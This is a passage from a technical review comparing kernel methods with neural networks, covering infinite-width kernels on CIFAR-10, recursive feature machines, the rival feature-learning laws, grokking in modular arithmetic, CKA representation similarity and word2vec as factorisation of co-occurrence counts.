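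Such pictures are unrealistic, so Li and colleagues limited the shifts to c pixels in each direction, which they call local average pooling. With c = 0 there is no pooling, and c = 32 gives global average pooling. The best values of c were 12 and 16 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of centred garments. The right amount of pooling thus depends on how much the position of objects varies, which people can often judge by looking at the pictures.

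Li and colleagues then replaced the raw pixels with patch features in the style of Coates and colleagues. They took 2,048 random 5 × 5 pixel patches from the training images, whitened them, and used them and their mirror images as detectors. A kernel computed from the detectors' responses gave the last result in this table. The first result comes from Lee and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues, and all are for last-layer kernels.

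| Kernel | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.6% |
| Eight convolutional layers, no pooling | 65.5% |
| The same, pooling over shifts of up to 12 pixels | 80.6% |
| The same, with mirrored training pictures | 82.1% |
| The same, with patch features as input | 88.9% |

Accuracy rises by 30 points, although the labels never change the features. Pooling accounts for half of this increase. The gain from replacing fully connected layers with convolutional ones probably comes from their local connections, not from reusing the same detectors everywhere. Lee and colleagues note that this reuse has no effect on the output of an infinitely wide network without pooling.

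The final accuracy, 88.92%, matched AlexNet's and was the best result Li and colleagues knew of for any classifier other than a trained neural network. The tangent kernel reached 88.36% with the same additions. Adding layers made the tangent kernel slightly worse, from 88.4% with five layers to 87.0% with fourteen. Patch features alone had reached 85.6%, even with 125 times as many sampled patches, so both the patches and the kernel's layered structure contributed to the accuracy.

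As Brooks argued, deep networks also depend on knowledge built into their architecture. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding pooling to a plainly trained convolutional network raised its accuracy by about 20 points or more, but the best pooled network was less than two points more accurate than the best pooled kernel. On CIFAR-10, the right structure can therefore matter more than feature learning. Structure may matter less on tasks where people don't know which changes to the input are irrelevant.

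### More data and its cost

Networks have a practical advantage with large training sets, because a kernel method must compare every pair of examples. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread these comparisons over many machines to find out how much kernels would improve with more data.

The kernels came from three network designs: a fully connected one, a convolutional one without pooling, and a ten-layer convolutional one with pooling called Myrtle. The training images came from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The squared error of all three kernels fell roughly as a power of the training set's size, over four to five orders of magnitude. It fell fastest for Myrtle and slowest for the fully connected kernel. The error showed no sign of reaching a limit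 in this range, so the gap on the original 50,000 images doesn't show the best that fixed kernels can do.

Trained on 1.6 million artificial pictures, the Myrtle kernel scored 89.1% on the real CIFAR-10 test set. ResNet-18, a standard deep network trained on the same pictures, scored 89.0%. The scores are nearly equal, but the quality of the artificial pictures may have limited both.

Adlam and colleagues also added altered copies of the real training images, enlarging the set from 50,000 to a million. The Myrtle kernel then reached 91.2%. The previous best was 89.8%, which Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues reached in 2020 with a similar kernel and only mirrored copies, although they had partly tuned that kernel on the test set. As of March 2023, Adlam and colleagues knew of no higher published accuracy for a kernel method on CIFAR-10. A network with the Myrtle design had scored 96.0% in 2020,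 so the kernel's error rate was still more than twice the network's.

| Year | Model whose features don't learn from labels | Accuracy | Deep network for comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | k-means patches, 4,000 centroids | 79.6% | Network of 2010 | 78.9% |
| 2011 | k-means patches, 6,000 entries, threshold encoder | 81.5% | Network of 2011 | 80.5% |
| 2019 | Tangent kernel, 11 layers with pooling | 77.4% | Same design | 82.9% |
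| 2019 | Kernel with local pooling and patch features | 88.9% | AlexNet (2012) | about 89% |
| 2020 | Kernel with pooling, averaged over altered copies | 84.8% | Same design | 86.7% |
| 2020 | Myrtle kernel, mirrored copies | 89.8% | Same design | 96.0% |
| 2023 | Myrtle kernel, a million altered copies | 91.2% | Same design (2020) | 96.0% |

In 2011, one layer of patch features could beat the deep networks of the day, but by 2019 the strongest fixed kernel only matched a network from seven years earlier. The accuracy gap between kernel and network also widened on new images. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later to resemble the original, the Myrtle kernel scored 79.4% and the Myrtle network 89.8%. Compared with the original test set, the kernel lost almost 12 points and the network about six, so the network's learned features seem to depend less on one particular collection of images.

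Learned features weren't always an advantage on data other than images. One task was to predict biological activity on a dataset of about 400,000 molecules. A kernel based on a graph network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms, reached an average precision of 0.265. Two plain graph networks scored 0.202 and 0.227, although the best network at the time reached 0.301.

Arora and colleagues give the time to compute a convolutional kernel with pooling as proportional to

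n² · P² · Q² · L

for n pictures of P × Q pixels and L layers. The number of pixels enters as a square because the method compares every position in one picture with every position in the other. For two CIFAR-10 pictures, that is 1,024 × 1,024, or about a million pairs of positions in each layer. Computing the Myrtle kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes around 300 hours on a graphics processor, while a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels takes less than a minute. The slower kernel lowers the error rate from around 40% to around 10%.

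A training set 20 times larger needs 20² = 400 times as many comparisons, or about 120,000 hours at the same speed. Fitting the weights takes more time on top of that. The direct method takes time proportional to n³, so Adlam and colleagues used an iterative one whose steps each take time proportional to n². For five million pictures, the table of similarities filled about 100 terabytes. Approximations that need less computation, such as describing every picture by its similarity to a small subset of the others, clearly lowered accuracy in their tests.

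ImageNet would take far longer. Its pictures usually enter a network at 224 × 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10, so each comparison takes 49² = 2,401 times as long. It also has 24 times as many training pictures, and therefore 576 times as many pairs. Together these factors multiply the 300 hours by almost 1.4 million, which would require about 47,000 graphics processors running for a year. For a convolutional network, the time for one pass through the training data grows only in proportion to the number of pictures and the number of pixels, so it would increase by a factor of about 1,200.

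Adlam and colleagues therefore tested the Myrtle kernel on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Two networks that other researchers had trained without altered copies of the pictures reached 43.1% and 45.4%. Training the networks on altered copies would have taken little extra computation per picture, but doubling the training set would have quadrupled the computation needed for the kernel.

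## Kernel machines that learn features

A kernel method can also revise its similarity function during training by checking which changes to an input alter its predictions and giving those changes more weight. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues built such a method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) and argued that fully connected networks learn features in much the same way. *Science* published the work in 2024. If they are right, feature learning doesn't require a neural network, and kernels lag behind networks partly because people have kept their similarity functions fixed.

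### The average gradient outer product

The method needs a measure of how much each input matters to a predictor f. The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at the point x, one for each input. Multiplying every slope by every other slope gives a square table called the outer product. The average gradient outer product is the average of these tables over the n training examples:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

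Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one input, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the slopes for two inputs.

Suppose there are 100 independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, and f(x) = x₁x₂. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, and the other 98 slopes are zero. The first two diagonal entries of M are the averages of x₂² and x₁², which are both 1. The entry that links the two inputs is the average of x₁x₂, which is 0, and all the remaining entries are also 0. The nonzero entries of M therefore correspond to the two inputs that f depends on, although neither input is correlated with f on its own.

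M can also capture combinations of inputs. If f(x) = x₁ + x₂, both slopes are 1 everywhere, so the four entries of M for these inputs are all 1. This matrix reflects that f depends only on the sum of x₁ and x₂, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves f unchanged.

### Recursive feature machines

The recursive feature machine puts M inside the similarity function. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a version of the Laplace kernel:

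K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

Here γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that every input counts equally.
2. Fit an ordinary kernel predictor, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K_M(x, xᵢ).
3. Compute the average gradient outer product of f on the training examples and make it the new M.
4. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

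In the x₁x₂ example, two training examples that agree on the first two inputs should get the same prediction. With equal weights, their squared distance averages 196, because each of the other 98 inputs contributes 2 on average. Two unrelated examples have an average squared distance of 200, so the kernel takes nearly the same value in both cases. With the correct M, the average squared distances are 0 and 4.

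The true f is unknown, so the algorithm uses the slopes of its own first attempt. These can identify the relevant inputs even when the predictions are poor. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) tested recursive feature machines on products of a few unknown inputs, like the groups-of-four task that defeats fixed kernels. With 50 inputs, there are 230,300 possible groups of four. By the counting argument for that task, a fixed kernel with 50,000 examples can explain at most 22% of the variation in the labels, averaged over the groups. The recursive feature machine learned the task from the same number of examples in five rounds, and its matrix was concentrated on the four relevant inputs. The bound applies only to the first round, when the kernel is still fixed.

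### The same matrix in neural networks

The first layer of a network multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix W. The product WᵀW summarises how the layer treats the inputs. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, so it is large for inputs that the layer amplifies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to the network's average gradient outer product. They proposed the same for deeper layers, taking the gradients with respect to each layer's inputs. They call this the deep neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution).

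The researchers tested the ansatz on 121 small tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. The set-up favoured the ansatz because the first layer's weights started near zero and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW. Otherwise, random starting weights would add noise to the comparison.

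They also used CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. For four tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. In a network trained to detect rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the next four.

Both matrices show which pixels a network uses. A network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy relied on the eyes. Its accuracy fell by only 3.7 points when the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, but by 27.2 points when they replaced the eyes.

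A recursive feature machine learned almost the same pixel patterns as a neural network without using one. On twelve CelebA tasks, the input direction with the most weight in its matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the corresponding direction in a network's first layer. This comes much closer to showing a matching representation than equal accuracy would, but it covers only the first layer and mainly one direction per task. WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, also doesn't fully describe what the layer does, because two layers whose units are rotated versions of each other have the same WᵀW but produce different activity after the nonlinearity.

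The ansatz has weaker support from theory than from the correlations. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz for some special cases, such as a layer that starts at zero and learns from a single example. Their main theorem covers deep ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, in which the layers after the first are random and infinitely wide. In that setting, the relation holds for any first-layer weights, trained or not, so the theorem doesn't show that training produces it.

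### A rival law

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a different formula from the conditions that hold when training ends. They assume weight decay with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When training has converged, the pull of this penalty on each weight exactly balances the average pull of the errors. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where hᵢ is what the layer receives for example i, and ∇ₕℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. A model with one weight w and one training example shows that the two sides agree. If the input is 1, the target is 1 and λ = 0.25, minimising ½(w − 1)² + ½ · 0.25w² gives w = 0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16. Dividing 0.16 by 0.25 gives 0.64, which is w².

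Unlike the ansatz, this formula is a theorem and has no adjustable parameters. The ansatz often holds only if M is raised to a power that depends on the architecture. For example, in a network trained with weight decay, three purely linear layers that together multiply some direction by 8 will each multiply it by 2. The entry of WᵀW for that direction is 2² = 4, while the entry of M is 8² = 64, so the two match only if M is raised to the power 1/3.

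Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 examples have the input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the slopes are 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄, so M is concentrated on the first two inputs. But the network must also fit the rare examples, and the coefficient of x₃x₄ is fifty times larger, so most of the weight goes to the last two inputs. On a scale where 1 means two matrices are proportional, their formula scored 0.994 against the trained weights and M scored less than 0.068.

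Few real datasets look like this. In ordinary fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, both formulas correlated with the trained weights, the new one generally more strongly. Boix-Adsera and colleagues explain the agreement for a family of kernels in which both matrices are sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in how they measure the similarity of a pair, and the two measures were almost proportional on a task where the researchers compared them.

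The theorem's formula correlates poorly with the weights for most of training and matches them only near the end, so it describes finished features better than how they develop. The theorem would also hold for a network that had memorised random labels, so it can't explain what makes features useful.

The recursive feature machine works with either M or the formula proposed by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, regardless of which describes neural networks better. When they used their formula in place of M in step 3, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the original algorithm and 83.7% for a fixed kernel.

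### Accuracy on tables

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the recursive feature machine with earlier methods on the 121 tabular tasks. The random forest in this table was the best of 179 methods in an older study of the same data.

| Method | Learns features | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | yes | 85.4% |
| Laplace kernel | no | 83.8% |
| Neural tangent kernel | no | 82.7% |
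| Random forest | yes | 82.0% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | no | 81.8% |
| Fully connected network | yes | 79.4% |

The recursive feature machine beat the network by six points, but the fixed Laplace kernel also beat the network by 4.4. On these mostly small tables, choosing a kernel method therefore mattered more than learning features. Learning features helped mainly on the larger datasets, where the fixed kernel generally made more errors. Training the recursive feature machine took 40 minutes for all the tasks, compared with five hours for the networks.

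On a second benchmark, the recursive feature machine generally outperformed gradient-boosted trees and several deep networks, using 3,600 hours of computation against 20,000 for the others. These comparisons predate the pre-trained networks that now lead the rankings for tables. xRFM, published in 2025, adapts the method to larger tables by splitting the rows into groups with a decision tree and fitting a separate machine to each group.

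### Delayed generalisation in arithmetic

Neural networks sometimes fit all their training examples early, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. It first attracted attention in transformers that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock (60 + 3 = 2 modulo 61).

Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced a simple case of it with 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks. They drew a small star in the corner of each picture, coloured according to the picture's class. The recursive feature machine classified every training picture correctly from the first round, but only 55.8% of the test pictures. Over further rounds, its matrix steadily concentrated on the star and test accuracy rose to 100%, but training accuracy didn't reflect this progress because it was already perfect.

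*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) reports that Neil Mallinar and colleagues found grokking in recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic in 2024, and replicates the result. For addition modulo 61, each number switches on one of 61 units, so a pair of numbers is a list of 122 zeros and ones. In this local code, 5 is no closer to 6 than to 40. A fixed kernel treats all pairs that differ in both numbers as equally far apart, whether or not they have the same sum. Trained on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs, the recursive feature machine eventually got all the others right.

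The matrices it learned are made of blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so each entry in a block depends only on the difference between two numbers, modulo 61. In effect, the machine learned to place the numbers on a circle, though nothing in the input code indicates this arrangement. Boix-Adsera and colleagues got the same kind of structure and perfect accuracy with their formula, but their matrix was different, even though both machines had trained on the same pairs. So this task has more than one good representation, and even closely related methods can learn different ones.

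Tomàs and colleagues then found training sets from which the machine learns nothing useful. They trained it on every pair except those that add a number to itself, such as 7 + 7, and tested it on these 61 pairs. It got all of them wrong, although it had seen 98% of the table. In this training set, every pair (a, b) comes with its mirror image (b, a). When they removed one random pair but kept its mirror image, test accuracy rose to 98%. When they removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero, however many they removed.

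The effect was less abrupt in other cases. A machine with a quadratic kernel reached 62% after 100 random pairs were removed and 91% after 200. For multiplication, the Gaussian version needed about 20 removals. Tomàs and colleagues connect the failure to the features, which encode ways of changing a pair without changing its sum. When they started a machine with features for only some of these changes, it generalised only to pairs that those changes can reach.

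A random split almost never has such a symmetry, so this failure is unlikely to occur by accident. Other weaknesses appear under more ordinary conditions. In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found that recursive feature machines do considerably worse than networks on modular arithmetic when some training labels are wrong, when some kinds of example are much more common than others, or when the numbers are encoded in a complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap and occasionally put the kernel machine ahead. This suggests that the gap comes partly from how the machine fits its labels, not only from its features.

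### A proof for retrained kernels

These experiments don't establish how many examples the method needs in general. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for a simplified version in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*. This version gives each input a single weight, equal to the average squared slope, so it ignores the off-diagonal entries of M. It also draws new examples in each round, rescales the weights, and adds a small minimum so that no input drops out permanently.

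Their main example of a target has four relevant inputs out of d:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

With few examples, a fixed kernel detects only the simple part, x₁ + x₂. The slopes of the fitted function show that the first two inputs matter, so the next round gives them more weight. The term x₁x₂x₃ then has only one input without extra weight, x₃, which makes the term about as easy to detect as a single input. Once x₃ also has more weight, x₄ can be picked up in the same way.

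A target's difficulty depends on its leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to introduce inputs as gradually as possible. The example has a leap of 1. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ on its own has a leap of 4, because no simpler term introduces any of its inputs first.

Zhu and colleagues proved that slightly more than d^(leap − ½) examples per round are enough, and that the number of rounds needed doesn't grow with d. A fixed kernel needs more than dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, no matter how few of the inputs affect it. The table below compares the requirements for d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Its last column comes from an earlier proof about networks with one hidden layer.

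| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Retrained kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 10¹⁶ | 1 million | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |

So retraining removes most of the fixed kernel's disadvantage when the target has intermediate steps, and less of it when the target has none. The retrained kernel needs fewer examples than the network for a leap of 1 and more for larger leaps. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the retrained kernel usually did better than networks trained with a standard method, and at worst about as well. With 500 inputs and about 270 examples per round, it identified all four relevant inputs of the first target.

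The proof assumes that the inputs are independent, either Gaussian or random +1s and −1s, which pixels and words are not. Zhu and colleagues' targets are also hierarchical only in the sense that later terms contain more of the original inputs, whereas in the random hierarchy model a learner has to build features from other features. A recursive feature machine has one level of learned features, because it only reweights and mixes its original inputs before it applies a kernel. The theorems that separate one hidden layer from two therefore give reason to expect it to have trouble with tasks that require building features from other features, although those theorems are about networks.

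### Whether learned features explain accuracy

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, question a different part of the argument. Researchers often measure feature learning by how much a network's internal similarities change during training. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones, from which nothing general can be learned. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a common measure of change was about the same for both. On an artificial task, the measure differed between true and shuffled labels, but the difference vanished when the researchers rescaled the network's output, even though rescaling hardly affected the network's errors on new data.

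Göring and colleagues show that a large change in features need not be useful. On the symmetric arithmetic tables, for example, the kernel machine learned features that didn't help on the test pairs. This doesn't show that feature learning is unimportant. Göring and colleagues attribute the advantage of networks over fixed kernels to it, and on artificial staircase targets they found that networks beat their own tangent kernels by orders of magnitude once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

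Fixed features do work well on small samples. On CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues found that a deep network and its tangent kernel had similar error rates up to about 10,000 training images. Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 input variables, of which three mattered. An ordinary kernel matched networks when trained on up to about 580 examples but was far behind at 1,700. The kernel's slopes identified the three variables with about 24 examples, so the information was available long before a fixed similarity function could use it.

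### Networks as adaptive kernels

The result that very wide networks behave like fixed kernels assumes that a network with m units divides the sum of their outputs by √m. If the network divides by m instead, each unit's activity has to change during training by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so even an infinitely wide network learns features.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, showed that infinitely wide networks that learn features are kernel machines too. After training with weight decay, the network's output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, passed through a final function. The similarity function itself depends on the training data. They checked this on a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 pictures from two classes. With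 weight decay, the predicted kernel reproduced the network's outputs well. Without it, the final network was not a kernel predictor of this form.

These adaptive kernels had lower test loss than the corresponding fixed ones on standard datasets. Kernel machines can therefore learn features. But obtaining these kernels requires solving equations that describe the final state of every layer of the network, so they are useful for analysing networks, not as a simpler replacement. The recursive feature machine is the better test of whether a simple learner is enough, because it computes its kernel without reference to any network.

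### Natural images

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested recursive feature machines on several sets of small images. On pictures of clothes and handwritten characters, these machines could be more accurate than fully connected networks and were competitive with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. On photographs of house numbers, feature learning raised a Gaussian kernel's accuracy by 20 points. The study was mainly about tiny changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier. Recursive feature machines resisted these changes almost as well as fixed kernels and nearly always better than fully connected networks, though extra rounds of feature learning made them more vulnerable.

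Yadav and colleagues ran only limited tests on CIFAR-10, where objects vary more in position and appearance. A recursive feature machine on raw pixels would probably struggle there because it has no convolution or pooling to handle changes in position. Its matrix can record that the pixels around the eyes matter, which helps if every face is in the same place, but no fixed set of pixels identifies a dog that can be anywhere in the picture.

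Size is a further obstacle. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, M has 9.4 million entries. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it has almost 23 billion. Keeping only the diagonal would make M small enough, but M could then no longer represent mixtures of pixels. The kernel would also still have to compare every pair of training pictures.

### Language

On language, the method has worked well when trained on the internal activity of a large network. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, fed text to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the activity in each layer. They then trained recursive feature machines on these recordings to detect, for example, whether a passage contains a hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model has made up. The table gives accuracies for detectors that combine all layers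 and use the same type of model throughout.

| Test | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 93.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| HaluEval, general | 83.7% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% | 61.4% |
| HaluEval-Wild, six types of query | 64.5% | 63.7% | 66.7% |

The best detector on each test used a recursive feature machine, sometimes together with linear regression. But the margins over purely linear detectors were small, and on the last two tests they were within the reported uncertainty of four to six points. If a weighted sum of the language model's activity does almost as well, the model has already formed most of the representation of the text. These results show that recursive feature machines can read a deep network's representation well, but not that they can learn such a representation themselves.

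A kernel trained on raw text would have to learn it from the words themselves. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped to extend their approach to architectures such as transformers, and thought it might eventually make large language models cheaper to train. Their current algorithm is far from that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a context of ten, a local code has 500,000 inputs, so M would have 250 billion entries. M would also hold separate weights for the same word in each position, so what the machine learned about "dog" as the third word would not carry over to "dog" as the fourth. A billion words of training text would require about 10¹⁸ comparisons in every round.

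## Comparing the representations themselves

A recursive feature machine and a neural network can learn almost the same pixel pattern in their first stage. To look for matches deeper in a network, or between models built in very different ways, researchers need a measure of how similar two representations are.

### Centred kernel alignment

One model may describe a picture with 500 units and another with 40,000 features, so nobody can compare them unit by unit. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare how the two models relate the pictures to one another. They run the same n examples through both models, record the activity, and subtract each unit's average. For each model, they then compute the dot product of the activity for every pair of examples. This gives two n × n tables of similarities, K and L, and the measure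 is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two representations using each one's table of similarities between inputs. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because CKA uses only these tables, it also works for a kernel method, which doesn't compute its features explicitly.

Reordering the units, rotating the whole representation or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change CKA, but rescaling a single unit does. Some older measures don't change even then, and give two representations a perfect score whenever weighted sums can convert each into the other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures become useless once a representation has at least as many units as there are examples. On the 5,000 or so training pictures of the 2007 PASCAL data, such a measure would give Fisher vectors, which have 40,960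 numbers, a perfect score against nearly any other representation of that size.

CKA correctly pairs up the corresponding layers of two networks that started from different random weights, a basic test that the older measures failed. It works even if the networks differ in width. It also shows that wider networks learn more similar representations.

A high score can still hide an important difference. Here are two made-up representations of four pictures, with two units each:

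| Picture | Model A, unit 1 | Model A, unit 2 | Model B, unit 1 | Model B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Models A and B have a CKA of 0.99 because the first unit, which they share, varies three times as much as the second and accounts for most of the variation in both tables. But in model A the second unit alone separates pictures 1 and 3 from pictures 2 and 4, while in model B the same task is an "exclusive or", which no linear classifier can solve.

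The score can also be low when the difference is trivial. If two uncorrelated units vary equally and the activity of one is tripled, the old and new representations have a CKA of only 0.78, although a linear classifier could perform equally well with either. Kornblith and colleagues consider this sensitivity to scale an advantage, because gradient descent learns first from the directions in which activity varies most, and networks with different random starts tend to share those directions.

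Differences in design can also lower the score. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and found that CKA scores grouped them by architecture. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can understate the similarity between layers of different types. A simple model may therefore score low against a deep network because of how it is built rather than what it has learned.

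Researchers also use CKA in distillation, according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025). A student model trained to raise its CKA with the teacher has to match the teacher's similarities between examples, which Ba and Caruana's student models did not have to do.

### Edges and curves in image networks

Simple methods match the first layer of an image network well. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied sparse coding to patches of natural photographs. Sparse coding looks for a dictionary of patterns dⱼ from which it can rebuild every patch x using only a few patterns at a time. One common version minimises

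‖x − Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

over the patterns and the weights aⱼ. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. Olshausen and Field's method used no labels, but most of the patterns it found were short edges, each at a particular place and angle.

*Curve Detectors*, an article about a group of units in image networks, reports wide agreement that filters of this kind often form in the first convolutional layer of trained networks. Coates and colleagues got similar edge detectors from k-means clustering. So the first layer's features come largely from the statistics of photographs, and a network doesn't need labels or depth to find them. This helps explain why random image patches worked so well as features on CIFAR-10.

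Curve detectors, units that respond to a curved line with a particular orientation, come a few layers later. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied how InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) builds its curve detectors out of detectors for lines and edges. They then wrote a small program that fills in the weights of a new network by the same principles, without copying the trained weights. The program sets the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, and those in the last layer detect curves.

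When Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks artificial curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-written units responded much like the learned ones. The match was weaker on more varied input, because the hand-written detectors handled colours and textures poorly. A learned curve detector has to find the edge of a cup against a patterned tablecloth as well as a clean curve on a blank background.

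This is a rare case of people writing down part of a deep network's representation by hand, including the intermediate steps. Unlike the designers of SIFT and HOG, they had a trained network to study first. The result is readable, but it still needs five layers to get from pixels to curves.

Curves are also an easy target. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) calls curve detectors unsurprising, because biologists had already found them in animals' visual cortex and it is easy to see how edges could combine into curves. The article describes a less obvious family of units, which respond where fine detail on one side of a boundary meets coarse detail on the other.

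Later layers are probably harder to match. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets learned similar early layers but different later ones. A simple method based only on what photographs have in common might therefore reproduce the early layers, but it would also have to learn from the particular task to reproduce the later ones.

### Word2vec as a factorised table of counts

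Words allow a more complete comparison, because researchers can derive some learned word vectors directly from counts. The best-known program for learning word vectors is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It gives each word two vectors, w for when the word is in focus and c for when it is a neighbour. It trains on real pairs of words that occur near each other in a text. For each real pair, it also trains on k fake pairs, in which it picks the neighbour at random. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

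In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this training aims at. Suppose first that the vectors are so long that every dot product can take its best value independently. For a given word and neighbour, real pairs turn up in proportion to P(w, c), the probability that the two occur together, and fake pairs in proportion to k · P(w) · P(c). The best estimate is the true share of real pairs:

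σ(w · c) = P(w, c) / (P(w, c) + k · P(w) · P(c))

Solving for the dot product gives

w · c = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))] − ln k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If "ski" and "snow" occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, this term is ln 8 = 2.08. With k = 5, the best dot product is 2.08 − 1.61 = 0.47.

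Word2vec therefore does much the same as a program that counts how often words occur together, puts the results in a table with a row and a column for every word, and approximates that table as a product of two narrow ones. For 25,000 words, the full table has 625 million entries, while the two narrow tables, with 300 numbers per vector, have 15 million in total. The approximation can't reproduce every entry, so it keeps the broad patterns, and words with similar rows get similar vectors.

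The details of the table matter. A pair that never occurs gets a pointwise mutual information of minus infinity, and plain least-squares factorisation of such tables gives poor word vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a better-behaved entry:

M = 2(R − 1) / (R + 1), where R = P(w, c) / (P(w) · P(c))

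For R = 2, M is 0.67, close to ln 2 = 0.69, but M always stays between −2 and 2. Some of the same researchers showed earlier that ordinary word2vec training approximately factorises this table.

### Why the months form a circle

Inside large language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Nobody designs the models to do this, and Karkada and colleagues trace it to the way people write about months. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months are associated depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January appears with February about as often as November appears with December, and much more often than it appears with July.

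If C(d) is the association between months d apart, the table for the twelve months has C(i − j) in row i and column j, so each row is the row above shifted by one place, as in the recursive feature machine's matrices for modular addition. The eigenvectors of such a table, which are the lists of numbers that it only rescales, are waves. Multiplying the table by the list cos(2πkj/12) gives

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), with λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

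This works because C is the same for d months forward and d months back, so the sine terms cancel. The sine wave with the same k is also an eigenvector, with the same λₖ.

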